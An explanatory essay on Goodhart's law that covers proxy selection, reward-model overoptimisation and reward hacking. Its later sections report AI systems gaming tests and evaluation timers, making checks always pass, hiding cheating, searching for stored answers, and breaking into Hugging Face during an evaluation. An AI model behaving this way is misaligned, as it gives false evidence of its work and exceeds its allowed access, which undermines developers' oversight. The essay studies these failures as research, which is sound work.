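Selecting on an imperfect proxy doesn't always do harm. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, treat the proxy as the goal plus an independent error. They find that the effect on the goal of selecting an ever smaller top fraction depends on the tails of the error, meaning how often very large errors occur.

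Suppose 10,000 people apply to an employer, and their quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1. A screening score equals quality plus an error with a standard deviation of 0.1, so the correlation between score and quality is 0.94. The table shows the average quality of the people selected under each kind of error. With the power law, the chance of an error larger than x is proportional to 1/x³ when x is above a minimum size.

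| Error in the score | Top 10% (1,000 people) | Top 0.1% (10 people) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.95 | 1.00 |
| Normal | 0.91 | 0.97 |
| Exponential | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Power law | 0.91 | 0.69 |

The distribution of the errors hardly matters among the top 10%, but among the top 0.1%, stricter selection has helped if the errors are normal, made no difference if they are exponential, and done harm if they follow the power law. An employer who tested the score only on the top 10% would have little warning of this.

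Quality can't exceed 1, so a score far above 1 must contain a large error. To score at least 1.5, the best applicant needs an error of at least 0.5 and the worst needs one of at least 1.5. Under the power law, the smaller error is 27 times as likely. To score at least 3, they need errors of at least 2 and 3, and the smaller is only 3.4 times as likely. Very high scores are therefore weak evidence of quality, and as scores rise, the average quality of the applicants who get them falls towards 0.5, the average for all applicants. With exponential errors, the ratio between the two likelihoods stays the same at every high score, and with normal errors it grows.

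El-Mhamdi and Hoang suggest that selecting a fraction smaller than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive, where ρ is the correlation between proxy and goal. In this example, the employer would then select no fewer than the top 35%. But with power-law errors, average quality keeps rising until the employer narrows the selection to about the top 9%, so the rule's limit is too high here.

The tails of the goal also matter, because the very highest scores can be the most trustworthy if exceptional quality is more common than exceptional error. In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove that harder selection raises the average of a goal with no upper limit indefinitely if the errors are independent of the goal and large errors are rare enough. They also prove that the average of such a goal eventually falls back to its level without selection if the errors have much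 heavier tails than the goal.

Treating a proxy's error as independent of the goal is a strong assumption. Gaming can violate it, because people whom an honest score would reject often have the most to gain from inflating their scores. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) allows the error to depend on the goal. If both are normally distributed and the goal varies more than the error, selecting harder on the proxy still raises the goal without limit, even though the correlation between proxy and goal among those selected falls to zero. The paper's term for this is "benign" Goodhart. In its other example, cases with a low goal tend to have large errors, and selection drives the goal to its minimum. The goal falls faster when the error has a lighter tail, so the tails alone don't reliably predict how selection will affect the goal.

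The two papers use "strong" Goodhart differently. El-Mhamdi and Hoang apply it when proxy and goal are negatively correlated among those selected, which covers the power-law case in the table. Majka and El-Mhamdi require the goal to fall to its minimum, so for them the same case is only "weak".

*Take Goodhart Seriously* argues that nobody can know in advance where optimisation will become harmful. That is true of an employer whose only evidence comes from the top 10%, but an employer that can tolerate some mistakes can tighten selection gradually and check the quality of the people hired at each step.

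### Reward models and over-optimisation

Chatbot developers face a similar problem. They ask people which of two answers they prefer, and fit a *reward model* to predict these preferences. They then train the chatbot to give answers that the reward model scores highly. The reward model scores the chatbot's answers as a lender scores applicants, except that the developer is the one trying to raise the chatbot's score.

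*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives a small example of how this can go wrong, in which a chatbot has three possible answers to a question.

| Answer | How often the chatbot gives it | True quality | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 49% | 0.9 | 0.62 |
| B | 49% | 0.6 | 0.48 |
| C | 2% | 0.4 | 0.64 |

The average quality is 0.74. If the developer draws four answers and keeps the one with the highest reward, average quality rises to 0.84, because A usually beats B. With 100 draws, C is usually among the answers and gets selected, so average quality falls to 0.47.

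Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this rise and fall in GPT-3 models. Collecting enough human judgements was too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judges. They labelled 100,000 pairs of answers with this "gold" model, trained smaller reward models on most of those labels, and then optimised a chatbot against the smaller models. They did this either by drawing n answers and keeping the one the smaller model scored highest, or by reinforcement learning, which adjusts the chatbot itself so that its answers score higher.

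They measured how far the chatbot's answers had moved from their starting point by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two distributions. If d is its square root, the gold score when choosing the best of n answers followed

d(α − βd)

where α and β are constants that depend on the reward model. The score peaks at d = α/(2β) and then falls. The researchers chose this formula using data for up to 1,000 draws, and it went on to predict the results for up to 60,000. Larger reward models and more training data reduced the damage.

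Regressional Goodhart with normally distributed noise would have slowed the rise in the gold score but not reversed it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to the extremal variant. For example, a reward model might learn from ordinary answers that longer ones are better, and then reward answers that are far too long. They thought their chatbots were too weak to produce the adversarial variant.

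Kwa and colleagues later examined two open reward models and found that the scores looked mostly light-tailed, although one test was ambiguous. This result fits Gao and colleagues' explanation better than one based on rare, enormous and independent errors, but neither study measured errors against human judgement. Gao and colleagues' 2022 study used the gold model as a proxy for people, so it also couldn't capture the mistakes people make when judging answers.

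Gao and colleagues found no clear formula for the effect of the amount of data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose one in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*. They repeated the set-up with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and between 600 and 300,000 comparisons. The highest gold score that optimisation could reach grew roughly with √(log M), where M is the number of comparisons. If the score were exactly proportional to √(log M), going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons, a 500-fold increase, would raise it by only about 40%. A developer with more data can let the chatbot move further from its starting point, but the KL divergence should grow only in line with log M.

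### Passing the test without doing the task

Developers often train coding systems with automatic tests instead of a reward model. The tests are also proxies, because a program can pass them without doing what the developer wanted. Exploiting this gap is called specification gaming or reward hacking.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems independently of their developers, reports cases of reward hacking in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). According to *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of evaluation failures, these cases included models that exploited visible tests, used stored answers or tampered with the evaluation's timer. METR first inspected runs with unusually high scores. When it then read every run in three families of tasks, it found far more attempts, many of which had failed. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026), whose sources include OpenAI's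 own research, reproduces a model's written reasoning about making a check always succeed.

In 2026, METR found that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often on software tasks than any publicly tested model before it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. METR also estimated the model's "time horizon", the length of the tasks it can complete, measured by how long they take skilled people. The estimate ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270 hours, depending on how METR counted the cheating, so the test was of little use as a measure of ability.

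Gui (2026), in *Coding or Cheating?*, gave coding models 20 difficult repair tasks in a sealed environment with the answers removed. Nearly every model looked for an existing answer at some point, usually after an honest attempt had stalled. Gui deliberately chose hard tasks, so the results don't show how often models do this in everyday work. Some of the behaviour Gui counted, such as looking through installed software, can also be innocent.

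Models differ greatly in how often they exploit shortcuts. Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, tested 13 models from four developers on tasks that offered shortcuts, and at least one model never took them. *EvalSafetyGap* cites a benchmark in which DeepSeek-V3 exploited shortcuts in 0.6% of cases, while R1-Zero, a version trained further with reinforcement learning, did so in 13.9%. This suggests that the training encouraged the behaviour, but one pair of models isn't enough to establish a general rule.

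Specification gaming is also difficult to measure. METR's methods produced many false positives, and *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (2026) notes that researchers often rely on another language model to judge the records afterwards.

### How people and training processes optimise

| | Deployed classifiers | AI training |
|---|---|---|
| Who optimises | Applicants, doctors or lenders, for their own ends | The developer's training process, and sometimes the AI system during a task |
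| How hard and how fast | Usually a few attempts over weeks or years | Often thousands of attempts, in much less time |
| Whether anyone observes the true outcome | Often late, and sometimes only for accepted people | The developer can inspect any output, but careful checks are expensive and people can misjudge it |
| Whether anyone intends the gap | Sometimes | Not necessarily, though some models have written out plans to cheat |

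People usually stop gaming a rule when the effort exceeds the benefit. A training process has no such limit, so developers often add a penalty for moving far from the original model. This penalty works much like the applicant's effort in strategic classification. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, it had the same effect on the gold score as stopping training early. Kwa and colleagues prove that the penalty can fail completely if the errors have heavy tails. A model can then earn a very high average reward from rare, extreme outputs while hardly departing from its original behaviour.

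A developer can examine answers that the reward model scored badly and check whether the scores were wrong, whereas a lender can't find out if the applicants it rejected would have repaid.

It is harder to tell whether an AI system intends to cheat. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so reward can diverge from the intended goal without any intent to cheat. Gui describes searching for existing answers as a shortcut that models learned in training environments where the answers were accessible. Even so, some models tried other routes when one was blocked, and METR found that GPT-5.6 Sol tried to hide what it had done. Such behaviour is closer to the adversarial variant of Goodhart's law than anything Gao and colleagues expected from their models in 2022.

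### Performative prediction and Goodhart's law

Kehrenberg and colleagues reject the idea that performative prediction is just a repackaging of Goodhart's law. They accept that the law covers applicants who game a credit model, but in their navigation example, drivers cause a traffic jam without manipulating anything.

This example doesn't settle the matter, because the causal variant doesn't require manipulation either. The drivers slow the traffic much as the windmills slow the wind. El-Mhamdi and Hoang go further, suggesting that the strong form of the law may apply to almost any algorithm that changes its environment. They simulated 100,000 versions of a recommendation system, using a test that underestimated how addictive its content was. Test scores and true scores correlated at 0.8, but the version with the best test score had a true score of only 986, while the highest true score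 was 56,539. They present this as an illustration of the risk, not as evidence about real systems.

The better argument for keeping the ideas separate is that each covers cases the other doesn't. A self-fulfilling prediction changes the outcome but becomes more accurate, so the relationship between prediction and outcome doesn't collapse. In the regressional variant of Goodhart's law, selecting on a proxy also selects for noise, even if the data never change.

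The ideas also have different histories. *Performative Prediction*, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner's review, traces its subject to the economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that an authoritative economic forecast would change the activity it was meant to predict. Later scholars replied that a forecast could in principle match the outcome it caused. That debate was about whether predictions can be correct, whereas Goodhart was concerned with using a measure for control.

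### Which lessons carry over to AI training

A developer can follow the advice to compare the label with an independent measure by having experts review a sample of answers, or by running tests that were not used in training. The sample should include answers with ordinary scores as well as high ones, since METR found many failed attempts only by reading all the runs.

A lender can make a score harder to game by giving it less weight, and a developer can similarly stop optimising before the reward model becomes unreliable. Collecting new labels also helps. Gao and colleagues calculate that training in several rounds, with a new reward model each time, should reduce the extremal effect but not the regressional one. Their calculation assumes each round works as well as the first, which they didn't test.

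Other lessons transfer poorly to AI systems. Estimates of how hard gaming is, like those from Kenya, are useful only while that difficulty stays roughly the same. For an AI system, it can change with each round of training, so a shortcut that one version never finds may be easy for the next. Secrecy is less dependable, because a system that can search its surroundings may look for the hidden test. Random acceptance is usually unnecessary, because the developer can inspect any output.

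A lender can often tolerate some gaming because the losses are limited and it can change the rule later. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, argue that tolerating gaming is unsafe with very capable AI systems. They model an agent that knows its environment well and maximises a fixed proxy for the outcomes its designer wants. Under their conditions, the agent does worse than one acting at random unless the proxy contains an impractically large amount of information about the designer's preferences. An agent acting at random is fairly harmless because it achieves little, and an agent of limited ability can be useful.

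The result depends heavily on the proxy staying fixed. Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that most known reward hacking has been benign and that developers can usually correct the objective afterwards. More serious cases have since occurred, including a July 2026 incident, cited in *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, in which OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during an evaluation. Correcting the objective afterwards is enough only if the system can't do irreversible harm first.
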